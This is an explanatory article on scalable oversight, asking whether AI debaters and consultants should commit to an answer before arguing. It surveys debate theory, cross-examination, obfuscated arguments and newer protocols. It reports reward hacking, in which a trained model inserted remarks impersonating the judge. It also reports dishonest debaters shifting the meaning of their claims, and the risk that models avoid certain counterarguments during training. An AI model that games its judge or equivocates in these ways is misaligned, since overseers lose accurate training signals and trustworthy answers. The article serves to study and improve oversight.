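# Should AI Systems Commit to an Answer Before Arguing for It?

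## What it means for an AI system to commit to an answer first

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. The supervisor, or *judge*, may be a person or a weaker AI model. In several proposed methods, a capable system states an answer to a question and argues for it, and a judge who knows less decides whether to accept it. The judge's decisions can then serve as the reward in training, so that the system learns to give more of the answers that judges accept. Anyone who designs such a method has to decide whether to require *commitment*, which means that the system states its answer before the argument starts and cannot change it without penalty during the argument.

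In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train AI assistants, people score a model's outputs and training pushes the model toward high scores. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, point out that if people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this process teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed something close to this in mathematics. They trained one of Google's Gemini models with a smaller Gemini model as the judge, and used the answer key only to measure accuracy. Eventually the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. Among other tricks, the model had learned to insert remarks into its solutions that impersonated the judge or a reviewer. Less than a third of the way through training,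 about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks.

### Debate and the holiday example

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed helping the judge by adding a second system as capable as the first. Both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which the judge picks a winner. The debate is zero-sum. OpenAI's plain-language companion to the paper, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares the judge to a jury hearing expert witnesses. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this claim as something to test in each setting.

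"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, who are asked where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob would win if the debate ended there. Alice replies that Bali is out because the passport won't arrive in time. The judge had not thought of the passport, and Alaska now looks right. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, which puts Bali back in front. The judge could have felt sure after Bob said Bali, and again after Alice mentioned the passport, without knowing the fact that came next. The debate therefore continues until one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

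Suppose that Alice, instead of mentioning the passport, had said: "Wait, no...Hawaii!" Irving and colleagues say Bob should then win. Hawaii may well be the best holiday of the three, but Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska, and Alice has stopped defending Alaska. If Alice could switch destinations whenever she ran into trouble, Bob would have to refute every destination she might name. With a penalty for switching, the debate can follow a single line: a proposal, its best rival, the best objection to the rival, and the best reply. The penalty also gives Alice a reason to start with Hawaii, since Bob can beat any weaker opening by naming a better place.

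Irving and colleagues acknowledge that it would be strange to require people to commit to an answer before debating it, because people learn from each other as they talk. Their argument for the rule concerns debaters at the end of training, when both already use the best arguments available. If such a debater changes its answer halfway through, its opening must have been poor. A system that has not reached that point may discover during the debate that it was wrong, and the rule then penalizes it for saying so.

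### Consultancy and market making

In *consultancy*, a single system, the consultant, argues for one of two answers without an opponent while the judge questions it. Michael and colleagues introduced the format as a baseline for debate. In their version, the experimenter assigns the answer at random, so the consultant defends a false answer half the time. They wanted to represent a worst case of training on human feedback, in which an adviser knows the facts but may not report them. In *open consultancy*, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, studied both versions and added *open debate*, in which one debater chooses an answer and the opponent has to defend the other. Earlier experiments with language models had assigned both sides of a debate, although the 2018 proposal lets debaters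 choose what they argue for.

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) pairs two models, neither of which defends an answer. One forecasts what the judge will believe at the end of the procedure. The other looks for an argument that would move the judge as far as possible from that forecast. The first model then forecasts again with the argument in view, and the rounds continue until the forecast stops moving. The final forecast is the output. A forecaster that did not revise along the way would score worse.

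*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests cooperation as an alternative to debate. Two consultants try to resolve their disagreement in front of a weaker judge, and judges did better with this method than with debate in 10 of 12 conditions. The study compares cooperation with competition, so it does not isolate the effect of a fixed answer.

### What the word "commit" covers

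"Committing first" doesn't specify who picks the answer, when the answer becomes final, or whether the system may take it back. Protocols with the same name differ on all three.

When the experimenter picks the answer, the system is instructed to defend it persuasively, whatever the system's own view and even if the answer is wrong. A system that picks its own answer may choose the one its reasoning supports or one it has learned that judges will accept, and the judge cannot easily tell which.

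There are at least three points at which an AI system can commit to an answer. First, it can be assigned an answer, which is then final before the system has reasoned about the question. Second, it can reason privately before committing. In the 2026 mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the solver reasoned in a section that neither the critic nor the judge could see, then published a solution ending in a final answer. The judge received a finished claim, but the solver had reached it by working on the problem. Third, a system can reason in the open and name its answer last, so the judge hears the whole argument before there is any claim to attack.

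An AI system can settle on an answer before stating it, so a rule about when to state an answer governs only the statement. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, had a small model write several lines of working before answering simple arithmetic questions, such as whether a sum of four numbers is even. They tracked the probability the model gave to each possible answer as it wrote. Its preference settled, on average, 17 to 31 tokens (word fragments) before the answer appeared, and sometimes it settled on the wrong answer.

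The 2018 proposal lets a system take back its answer, but a system that does so loses. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal forbid it in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), where a proposer writes its own solution, a critic chooses whether to agree, and neither may switch during a round. The 2026 mathematics experiment has the same effect through its scoring. In its three-turn version, the solver can reply to the critic but is prompted to argue as hard as it can against the critique. The judge is instructed to base its verdict only on the original answer, so a solver that notices its mistake at that stage gains nothing by admitting it.

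| Protocol | Who picks the answer | When it becomes final | Can the speaker withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate as proposed in 2018 | Each debater | Before the first argument | Only by losing |
| Debate with assigned answers | The experimenter | Before the debaters reason | No |
| Consultancy | The experimenter | Before the consultant reasons | No |
| Open consultancy | The consultant | Before the argument to the judge | No |
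| Proposer–critic debate | The proposer; the critic picks only whether to agree | Before the speeches | No |
| Debate training in mathematics (2026) | The solver | After private reasoning | No, the original answer counts |
| Market making | Nobody | When the forecast stops moving | Yes, at every round |

The judge can also answer first. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Participants then read a debate on the question and answered again, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After a consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The first answer is a baseline measurement, and judges face no penalty for changing it, so it is a much weaker commitment than a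 debater's in the 2018 proposal.

Judges can still decide too early on their own. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, judges entered probabilities before the first speech, updated them each round, and chose when to stop. In 33% of the cases where the judge was wrong, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, so the debaters could not respond to the judge's final reasoning. Irving and colleagues raise a related worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. If one debater opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, the other may have no argument that can persuade the judge.

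### Judge accuracy and selection accuracy

Two numbers can describe how well any of these protocols performs. *Judge accuracy* is how often the judge reaches the right answer. *Selection accuracy* is how often the system chooses to defend the right answer.

Suppose a consultant answers 100 questions with two options each and picks the right option on 80 of them, so selection accuracy is 80%. The judge cannot tell good picks from bad and accepts 90% of both. The judge then ends up with the right answer on 72 of the 80 good picks and 2 of the 20 bad ones, so judge accuracy is 74%, and the consultant is rewarded for 18 wrong answers. Now suppose that adding an opponent leaves the picks unchanged but makes the judge more suspicious of all of them, accepting 80% of the good picks and 40% of the bad. The judge is then right on 64 of the good picks and 12 of the bad ones. Judge accuracy rises only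 to 76% and selection accuracy is still 80%, but the number of rewarded errors falls from 18 to 8. A judge who accepted everything would have an accuracy of 80%, higher than in either case, but would reward every pick and so give the consultant no reason to change.

The invented figures follow a pattern that Kenton and colleagues reported in 2024. In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to follow the consultant when its choice was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they rejected more of the wrong choices but also more of the right ones.

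Elasky and colleagues measured the two quantities separately. On a set of abstract grid puzzles, their proposer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could solve 62.5% alone, while their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5%. Adding a critic raised the judge's score for labelling the proposer's solutions 14 points above its score under open consultancy, although the proposer generated its solutions the same way under both protocols. The judge's score gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, because plain accuracy would make a judge that approves nearly everything look better than it is.

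During training, the judge's accuracy matters because the system learns from the judge's verdicts. After training, as Irving and colleagues note, the debate is unnecessary and the system can just state its answer. Selection accuracy matters at this stage, since the user gets whatever answer the system selects, with no opponent to contest it. When the experimenter assigns the answers, selection accuracy does not apply, because the experimenter sets the share of correct answers.

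### A fixed target or an invitation to rationalise

Committing to an answer first is expected to make a false claim easier to attack, because the claim can't change. Irving and colleagues write that declaring the argument in advance "cuts down the space of arguments that must be covered". A dishonest debater who can revise may fit the lie to the facts that have already come out, while one who has committed must defend the same claim against every fact that turns up later. The opponent needs to find only one fatal flaw in the claim, and the judge needs to follow only the dispute about that flaw.

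The rival expectation is that fixing a claim encourages rationalisation. Once the answer is final, evidence is useful only for defending it, so the system may look for support and ignore evidence against it. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning in people. Something similar can happen within a single response from a language model. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for an answer the model has before it writes out any reasoning. Another paper from that spring describes the same idea in its title, *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026). Such reasoning shows a judge the case for the answer, which may have little to do with how the model reached it.

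Rewarding an AI system for winning can make it argue one-sidedly even when its instructions ask for candour. The critic in the 2026 mathematics experiment was prompted to confirm correct solutions, but it earned reward only when the judge ruled against the solver. It often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did and had started quibbling over the wording of problems, such as whether the numbers in a question should be real or complex.

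These two expectations could both be true of the same protocol, because the first concerns the work left to the opponent and the judge, and the second concerns the reasoning of the system that answers. Letting the system reason privately before it commits could prevent rationalising and still give the opponent and the judge a fixed answer to examine, but only if the private reasoning did not itself start from a settled answer. The judge cannot check this, because the judge never sees that reasoning.

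## Theory: why a claim that cannot change is easier to refute

In theory, commitment helps an honest debater because it forces a dishonest one to choose first. Suppose a liar wants the judge to accept a false answer, and an honest opponent knows the true one. The liar has several false answers to pick from, and the opponent has several possible replies. If the liar must state its answer first, the opponent can pick the reply that works best against it, but if the liar can wait for the reply, it can pick the false answer that works best against that reply.

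### The order of choices

Write W(l, r) for the statement that lie l convinces the judge in spite of reply r. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". A liar who must commit can be sure of winning only if

∃l ∀r W(l, r): there is one lie that survives every reply.

A liar who may choose afterwards can be sure of winning if

∀r ∃l W(l, r): for every reply, there is some lie that survives it.

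The first statement implies the second. If a single lie survives every reply, the liar can use it whatever the honest debater says. So a liar who can win under commitment can also win without it, and commitment never helps the liar. The second statement does not imply the first, as a game with two lies and two replies shows.

| | Lie 1 | Lie 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reply A | The judge believes it | The judge rejects it |
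| Reply B | The judge rejects it | The judge believes it |

If the liar must commit first, the honest debater wins by answering lie 1 with reply B and lie 2 with reply A. If the liar can wait for the reply, it wins every time by stating lie 1 after reply A and lie 2 after reply B, even though the lies and the judge are the same.

The honest debater has to hear the lie before replying. If the liar fixed its choice in secret, it could pick at random and win half the time against either reply, so the honest debater would get only part of the advantage.

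In a longer debate the two sides alternate, and a liar that doesn't have to commit can wait until the last move to choose its lie. The earlier it must choose, the fewer of the honest debater's moves it can take into account, so its chances get worse or stay the same. Irving and colleagues compared the two cases in a game about handwritten digits, and the honest player won more often in every condition when the liar had to commit.

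The proof assumes that W is the same under both rules. This assumption fails if the judge takes a firm opening statement as a sign of knowledge, because the same lie is then more convincing when it comes first. The formulas also show only that a good reply exists, not that the honest debater can find it. Finding it turns out to be the main difficulty.

### How a short debate can settle a large question

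Irving and colleagues use the example of counting the prime numbers up to some very large number. Checking whether one number is prime is easy, but there are far too many numbers to check. In a debate, Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number is left for the judge to test.

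For example, Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. She says that four are in 1–8, which is true, and three are in 9–16, which is false. Bob picks 9–16. Alice says that one is in 9–12 and two are in 13–16, and Bob picks 13–16. She says that one is in 13–14 and one is in 15–16, and Bob picks 15–16. Alice now has to name the prime. She says 15, and the judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5.

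It took four splits to cover 16 numbers, and each doubling of the range adds one more. A hundred splits would therefore cover the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, which is about a million trillion trillion. The judge only adds and subtracts. Alice's best strategy is to give the true total at the start, because Bob then has no winning reply.

The method fails if Alice can revise her counts after Bob picks a half. If he picks 9–16, she can say that there are only two primes there after all and that the extra one is in 1–8. If he picks 1–8, she can keep her count of four there and put the extra one in 9–16. This is the same as the game with two lies. Checking only the lower half would not refute "four and three", and checking only the upper half would not refute "five and two", but checking both halves would refute either claim.

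The same halving works for a simulation with an enormous number of steps. Alice states the final result and the state halfway through, Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat this within that half until the dispute is about one step. Irving and colleagues warn that this works only for deterministic simulations, in which each state fully determines the next.

### What the PSPACE result means

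Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues model the judge as an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If an AI system proposes a solution x and the judge only checks it, the pair can answer questions in NP, where solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. In symbols, the answer to question q is yes if ∃x H(q, x).

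An opponent who can reply with y turns this into ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means Alice has a statement that holds up against everything Bob could say. Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀ and lets the debate settle harder questions. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes is in PSPACE because a computer can go through the numbers one at a time and store only the current number, the running total and the working for each check. Finding the best move in a version of the board game Go with a limit on the number of turns is also in PSPACE.

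Irving and colleagues proved that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge under which perfect play leads to the right answer. The proof is short because, by a textbook result, every such problem has the form of a long alternation of ∃ and ∀. Debate follows this alternation, with one statement per turn. The order matters here, as it did with the two lies. If Alice could change x after hearing y, she would only have to satisfy ∀y ∃x H(q, x, y), which is easier and corresponds to a different question.

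The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, which limits how far it applies to real systems. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. The result still suggests that a weak judge need not be the bottleneck.

The judge may also need to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits of a debate that the judge must inspect. In their construction, Alice writes down every intermediate result of a computation, which they model as a network of simple logic gates. Bob then points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the output Alice claimed for that gate, and the gate's two inputs. For a network of about a million gates, the pointer takes 20 bits, so the judge reads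 23. They prove that, for every problem that a debate of polynomial length can decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They again assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Alice must also finish writing before Bob points, because otherwise she could choose values that make that gate's output follow from its inputs.

### Why both debaters may give the same answer

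In their experiments, Irving and colleagues test the rules of these games by making one player honest and the other a liar. If the honest player can beat every liar, honesty is the best strategy. In the training method they propose, neither debater is assigned to lie, so both can open with the same answer.

On a yes-or-no question, requiring the debaters to give different answers would force one of them to defend a false answer, and training would then reward that debater whenever it fooled the judge. Irving and colleagues did not want to train any system to deceive. If debaters who state lies tend to lose, the best opening answer is the true one, so two strong debaters will often open with the same answer. They can still compete, because the judge rewards whichever debater gives the most useful true information. One can win by showing that the other said something misleading.

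A debater can commit to a claim without claiming more than it knows. It may open by saying that the question is too hard to settle, if it can defend that claim. In an example from Irving and colleagues, a debate about a long board game is limited to 100 moves, and Alice says that the game will last too long for the debate to show who wins. The two debaters then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, her claim was wrong. For arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it.

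### What happened when people debated

In the theory, a claim has one meaning. A team at OpenAI tried debate with human experts in the second half of 2019 and found that this assumption often failed. *Writeup* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates on short but confusing physics problems. One problem was what happens to the water level in a glass when an ice cube with a large air bubble melts in it. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

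Early debates, in which debaters wrote freely, did not work reliably even when able, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant, then added a new question to regain control of the exchange. Sometimes a dishonest debater was the first to break down the problem and did so in a misleading way. Every later claim could then be true within that framing while the argument as a whole led to the wrong answer.

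Barnes and colleagues tried stricter formats, including having debaters commit to specific claims and focusing each round on a single claim. But the dishonest debater frequently had "wiggle room" to interpret the claim in whatever way helped at the time.

Their main example is an argument that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice together with the air inside it, or the ice alone. If it means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but that does not make the water spill over. If it means the ice and air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater switched between the two meanings, using the ice alone when the honest debater attacked the claim about displacement, and the ice and air together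 when the honest debater attacked the step from displacement to spilling.

The dishonest debater's wording had stayed the same, so it had formally kept its commitment. But it was choosing between two lies after hearing the reply, which commitment should prevent. The honest debater could explain the switch, but Barnes and colleagues found that the explanation did not reliably work when characters and attention were limited. A judge also can't simply rule against anyone who is vague, because honest debaters are vague too when they have only 250 characters to introduce an unfamiliar concept.

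The team behind these findings was revising its own rules as it went along. It had given up statistical comparisons with a baseline because they were slow, so the trials did not measure how much commitment helped. They do show that a motivated person can get around a commitment to a sentence.

### Cross-examination

The team's remedy was *cross-examination*, which commits debaters to what their words meant. A debater can question a copy of the opponent as it was just after writing a particular claim. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate and cannot communicate with other copies. The questioner may ask several times, perhaps ten, and show the judge whichever answer is most useful. The judge spends no time on these exchanges until a debater quotes them.

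Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rule with a debate about primes. The dishonest debater says there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. In the next round it claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. To support this, it splits the range again and claims three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10".

Each of these smaller claims is true on some reading. The primes up to 5 are 2, 3 and 5, and the primes between 5 and 10 are 5 and 7 if "between" includes both ends. But that reading counts 5 twice, so the two parts do not contain five different primes. If "between" excludes 5, no prime is counted twice, but the second part contains only 7. Without cross-examination, the dishonest debater can wait to see whether the honest one challenges the count or the addition before choosing a reading.

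So the honest debater asks a copy what "between 5 and 10" means, using only the signs <, > and =. The copy does not know which challenge is coming, and in the example it answers "greater than 5 and at most 10". The honest debater then challenges the count, because 7 is the only prime in that range. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have challenged the addition. If different copies gave different answers, the honest debater could show the judge both. A copy might also refuse to answer clearly. Barnes and colleagues hope that the judge would then not let the debater rely on the claim.

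People can't be copied as AI systems can, so the team devised substitutes. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can send the debate back to the round where the claim first came up. The opponent then chooses a meaning for the claim, and they replay the debate from there. This requires good faith, since a losing debater could keep sending the debate back. In another, each side has two members, one of whom leaves the room and later serves as the copy that has not heard the rest. The team had not tested this version. It also worried that training AI systems in debates that use copies might never stabilize, because a debater gains if its copies can coordinate with each other while staying unpredictable to the opponent.

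### From PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and colleagues say that, in theory, cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which contains PSPACE. A question belongs to NEXP if a "yes" answer always has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer could check in exponential time.

Halving a dispute requires an exact statement of the midpoint. In the prime example the midpoint is a number. In a long computation it is the entire contents of the computer's memory, which may be more than the judge could read. The liar can therefore give only a summary, which fits many states. Vast numbers of these may follow from the starting point, and vast numbers may lead to the claimed result, even though none does both. The honest debater cannot tell which half to challenge, because the liar has not settled on a state.

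Cross-examination solves this problem by letting the honest debater question copies of the liar from the start of the debate. Such a copy will have some answer to any question of the form "what is bit i of the memory at step k?", and together these answers form a full record of the computation, far too long to write out. If the claimed result is false, the record contains a faulty step. The honest debater, who in this model knows how the copies would answer, steers the halving towards that step until the dispute concerns a few bits that the judge can read. If the liar keeps to the record, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If the liar changes a bit to hide the error, the honest debater asks the copies about that bit and shows the contradiction.

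So the liar has committed to an enormous proof that nobody has written down, and the judge still looks at only a small piece of it. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a survey that ranks oversight methods by complexity class, also places debate at PSPACE and debate with cross-examination at NEXP. It adds that debate reaches a smaller class if we drop the assumption of perfect play and count only what the judge could verify.

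### Arguments too large for either side

Knowing that an argument has a flaw does not always help a debater find it. At the end of their 2019 work, Barnes and colleagues were starting to consider arguments too large for either debater to understand. Under their rules, the judge accepts an argument if the opponent cannot point to a flaw, so a dishonest debater can hide one error in a very long argument. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

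*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from cryptography. Alice and Bob debate whether a very large number is prime. The number is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, so both debaters know that it has factors, but no efficient method is known for finding them. A widely used encryption system depends on this difficulty. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and this number into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he cannot say which without finding a factor.

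The debate has the same form as the one about counting primes, and Alice's claims are just as fixed and clear. Bob has a winning reply at every turn, but he has to guess which half contains the error. In the counting debate, he had unlimited computing power and could always see which half was wrong. If he has to guess between two halves in each of 20 rounds, he finds a single hidden error about once in a million debates.

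The judge cannot reject every argument of this sort, because a true conclusion may also need a long argument, and a dishonest opponent can say just as plausibly that it must contain a mistake somewhere. Checking one step will not help much, because nearly every step in the bad argument is correct too.

One response to obfuscation, proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), is to make the debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The opponent then needs only enough computing power to go through those steps. This prevents obfuscation, but it also removes the saving of effort that made debate attractive. For a large piece of software, the debater would have to explain how and why every part of the code works.

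### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed *prover-estimator debate*, in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, states an answer and breaks her case into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, says how probable each claim is. Alice then picks one claim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She breaks that claim down in turn, and the process repeats until they reach a question that a person can judge directly. Alice gets a larger reward the further off Bob was, but only if she was right about the direction of his error.

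Suppose Alice offers ten claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each claim a one-in-ten chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is probably off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw among ten more claims in the next round, he is off by about 0.01. Alice earns very little because she cannot point to a probability that is badly wrong, so Bob wins. In the older protocol, the side that made an error won if nobody could find it.

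This is a problem for honest provers, because Bob can also cast a little doubt on every part of a sound argument. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that can withstand some doubt, a property Brown-Cohen and colleagues define as *stability*. Suppose each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the chance that its conclusion changes is at most ρ times ε, however the errors are correlated, so an argument with a lower ρ withstands doubt better.

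Their example is the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be unfavourable instead. The conclusion can therefore be at most four times as doubtful as the individual studies, so ρ is 4. An argument with a hundred steps that must all be right has a ρ of 100, because any one error invalidates it.

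The paper contains two guarantees:

- An honest prover can win against any estimator, provided it can find a stable way to break down the question and can answer the smaller questions that result.
- An honest estimator can hold a dishonest prover's average reward down, even if the prover's argument is unstable and obfuscated. The computing power this takes is not much greater than the prover's, as long as the number of claims per round stays small. The cost rises exponentially with that number.

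Both guarantees allow some failures, and the second holds on average over many questions, so a particular lie may still succeed. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 revision contains the repaired proof.

If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects even a correct argument. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe the result as no answer, which is safe but makes the method useless for such questions. Stability is only one of the things they say a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. The human judgments on which the debate finally rests also have to be right often enough. The developer also needs evidence that the models have not avoided good strategies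 during training, for instance by never trying certain counterarguments, to keep people from learning about them. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to obtain this evidence reliably.

Prover-estimator debate also loses the exchange of argument and counterargument. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem whether a better protocol could restore counterarguments and cross-examination without allowing obfuscation again.

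### Random checks on a fixed argument

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) found a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem, and commitment is central to it. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and commits to an answer for each. Bob can then object that her conclusion depends too delicately on the details, and if he is right, she loses. If he doesn't object, he picks one of the smaller claims at random, and the debate continues on that claim.

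Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the published papers in a field support some conclusion, when at most half do. She must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks one at random from those she counts as favourable, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false claim, even if he doesn't know which ones are false. If Alice instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the conclusion, a single error would overturn it and Bob would have to check all 50, so he objects and she loses.

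Bob's chance of following a lie from one round to the next is at least 1/ρ, so his chance of following it through d rounds is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ equal to 4 and three rounds, that is one in 64, so about 290 debates would catch a lie with 99% probability. If each claim rested on 99 smaller ones, checking everything would mean checking nearly a million items. The calculation depends on Alice fixing her answers before Bob draws. If she could see the draw first, she would tell the truth about the claim he drew and lie about another.

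Li and colleagues improve on prover-estimator debate in two ways. Their guarantee holds for each question separately, and Bob has one strategy that works against every dishonest Alice. In prover-estimator debate, his winning strategy may depend on hers, which makes good play harder to reach in training. But the new protocol does not extend to delicate arguments. Li and colleagues prove that any protocol whose only information about human judgment comes from asking people questions needs a number of questions that grows in proportion to ρᵈ, as theirs does. Handling delicate arguments would require more knowledge of how people judge.

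Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, remove the opponent. They object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful. In their protocols, a single system runs a long computation that draws on many human judgments, and it has to convince a checker who can verify only a few of those judgments.

One version uses a hash, a short fingerprint of a long text. The system computes the hash of its complete list of questions and answers, then sends the checker the hash and a cryptographic proof that the list leads to the stated result. The checker asks to see a few entries chosen at random and verifies them. If the system alters an entry, the list will no longer match the hash, unless the system has enough computing power to break the cryptography. If 1% of the entries were false, 300 random checks would find at least one about 95% of the time.

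Chen and colleagues also explain what goes wrong without the fingerprint. In their first attempt at another version, some questions depended on the answers to earlier ones, and the system sent entries only when the checker requested them. Many different sets of entries could then pass the later checks, and the system could choose among them after seeing what the checker requested. Requiring a checksum, a similar kind of fingerprint, at the outset prevented this. A fixed claim therefore helps a checker who has only random questions and no opponent to rely on, provided the system fixes its answers before it sees the questions.

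The fingerprint protocol also requires the result to be sturdy, meaning that a small share of wrong answers would not change it. Chen and colleagues can relax this requirement only when the source of the answers has a special algebraic structure, and there is no obvious reason to think human judgment has it. They cite a proof that no such protocol can work for every computation. If the result depends on every answer, the checker has to verify them all.

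## Theory: what a judge can learn from an advocate with a fixed conclusion

The protocols in the previous section let the judge check something, such as one number or a few random entries. But often a judge has only what an advocate chooses to present. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to one such case, a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer. What the judge can learn depends on how the advocate reached its conclusion and how it selected its evidence.

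### The clever arguer and the curious inquirer

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Bottom Line*, imagines two sealed boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Various signs help indicate which one, such as a blue stamp, which is more likely to appear on boxes with diamonds. The owners bid to hire a "clever arguer", who will tell buyers that the winning bidder's box holds the diamond. The owner of box B wins. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with signs that favour B and leaves out those that favour A. A second person, who is simply curious, lists the signs on both boxes before writing at the bottom that B has an 85% chance of holding the diamond.

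The arguer's conclusion depends only on who bid more. The diamond is in box B in some fixed share of the cases where an arguer writes "box B", and nothing the arguer adds higher up the page can change that share. The curious person would have written a different number if the signs had been different, so that number carries information about the boxes. Yudkowsky meant the story mainly as a warning about one's own thinking. Someone who doesn't want to pay for new brakes can find reasons why the car doesn't need them, but those reasons don't affect whether the brakes fail.

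A consultant with a randomly assigned answer is in the arguer's position, and its conclusion is right half the time however well it argues. A system that reasons first and commits last is closer to the curious inquirer, provided its reasoning determines its answer. One reader of *The Bottom Line* describes a case in between, in which someone starts with a tentative estimate of 65, when an unbiased look would give 45, and moves to 55 while working through the evidence.

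### What selected evidence can still tell a judge

The fixed share is an average, and a judge who hears the arguments can do better than the average. Suppose the diamond is in box B in half the cases in which an arguer speaks for B. The arguer can point to four or more favourable signs in 80% of the cases where the diamond is in B, but in only 20% of the cases where it is not. In 100 cases, the judge will hear a long list of four or more signs 50 times, and box B will hold the diamond in 40 of those. The judge will hear a shorter list the other 50 times, and box B will hold the diamond in 10. The arguments therefore help the judge tell good cases from bad, and a judge who accepts long lists and rejects short ones is right in 80 cases out of 100, although the arguer's conclusion is still right in only 50.

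To use selected evidence in this way, the judge has to know how the speaker selected it. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time, where that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. A speaker tosses the coin ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three tosses whatever they showed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven tosses were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails.

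In the comments, Yudkowsky describes how a well-informed judge should respond to the clever arguer. The judge starts by giving the arguer's conclusion a 50% probability. Each new point raises that probability, because it rules out the possibility that the arguer had nothing more to offer. When the arguer stops, the probability drops sharply, because the arguer evidently has no more points. Another commenter suggests comparing the arguer's case with the one the same arguer would make if the evidence were evenly balanced. A stronger case should raise the judge's confidence and a weaker one should lower it, though the judge learns almost nothing from an arguer who is interrupted by chance after the first sentence.

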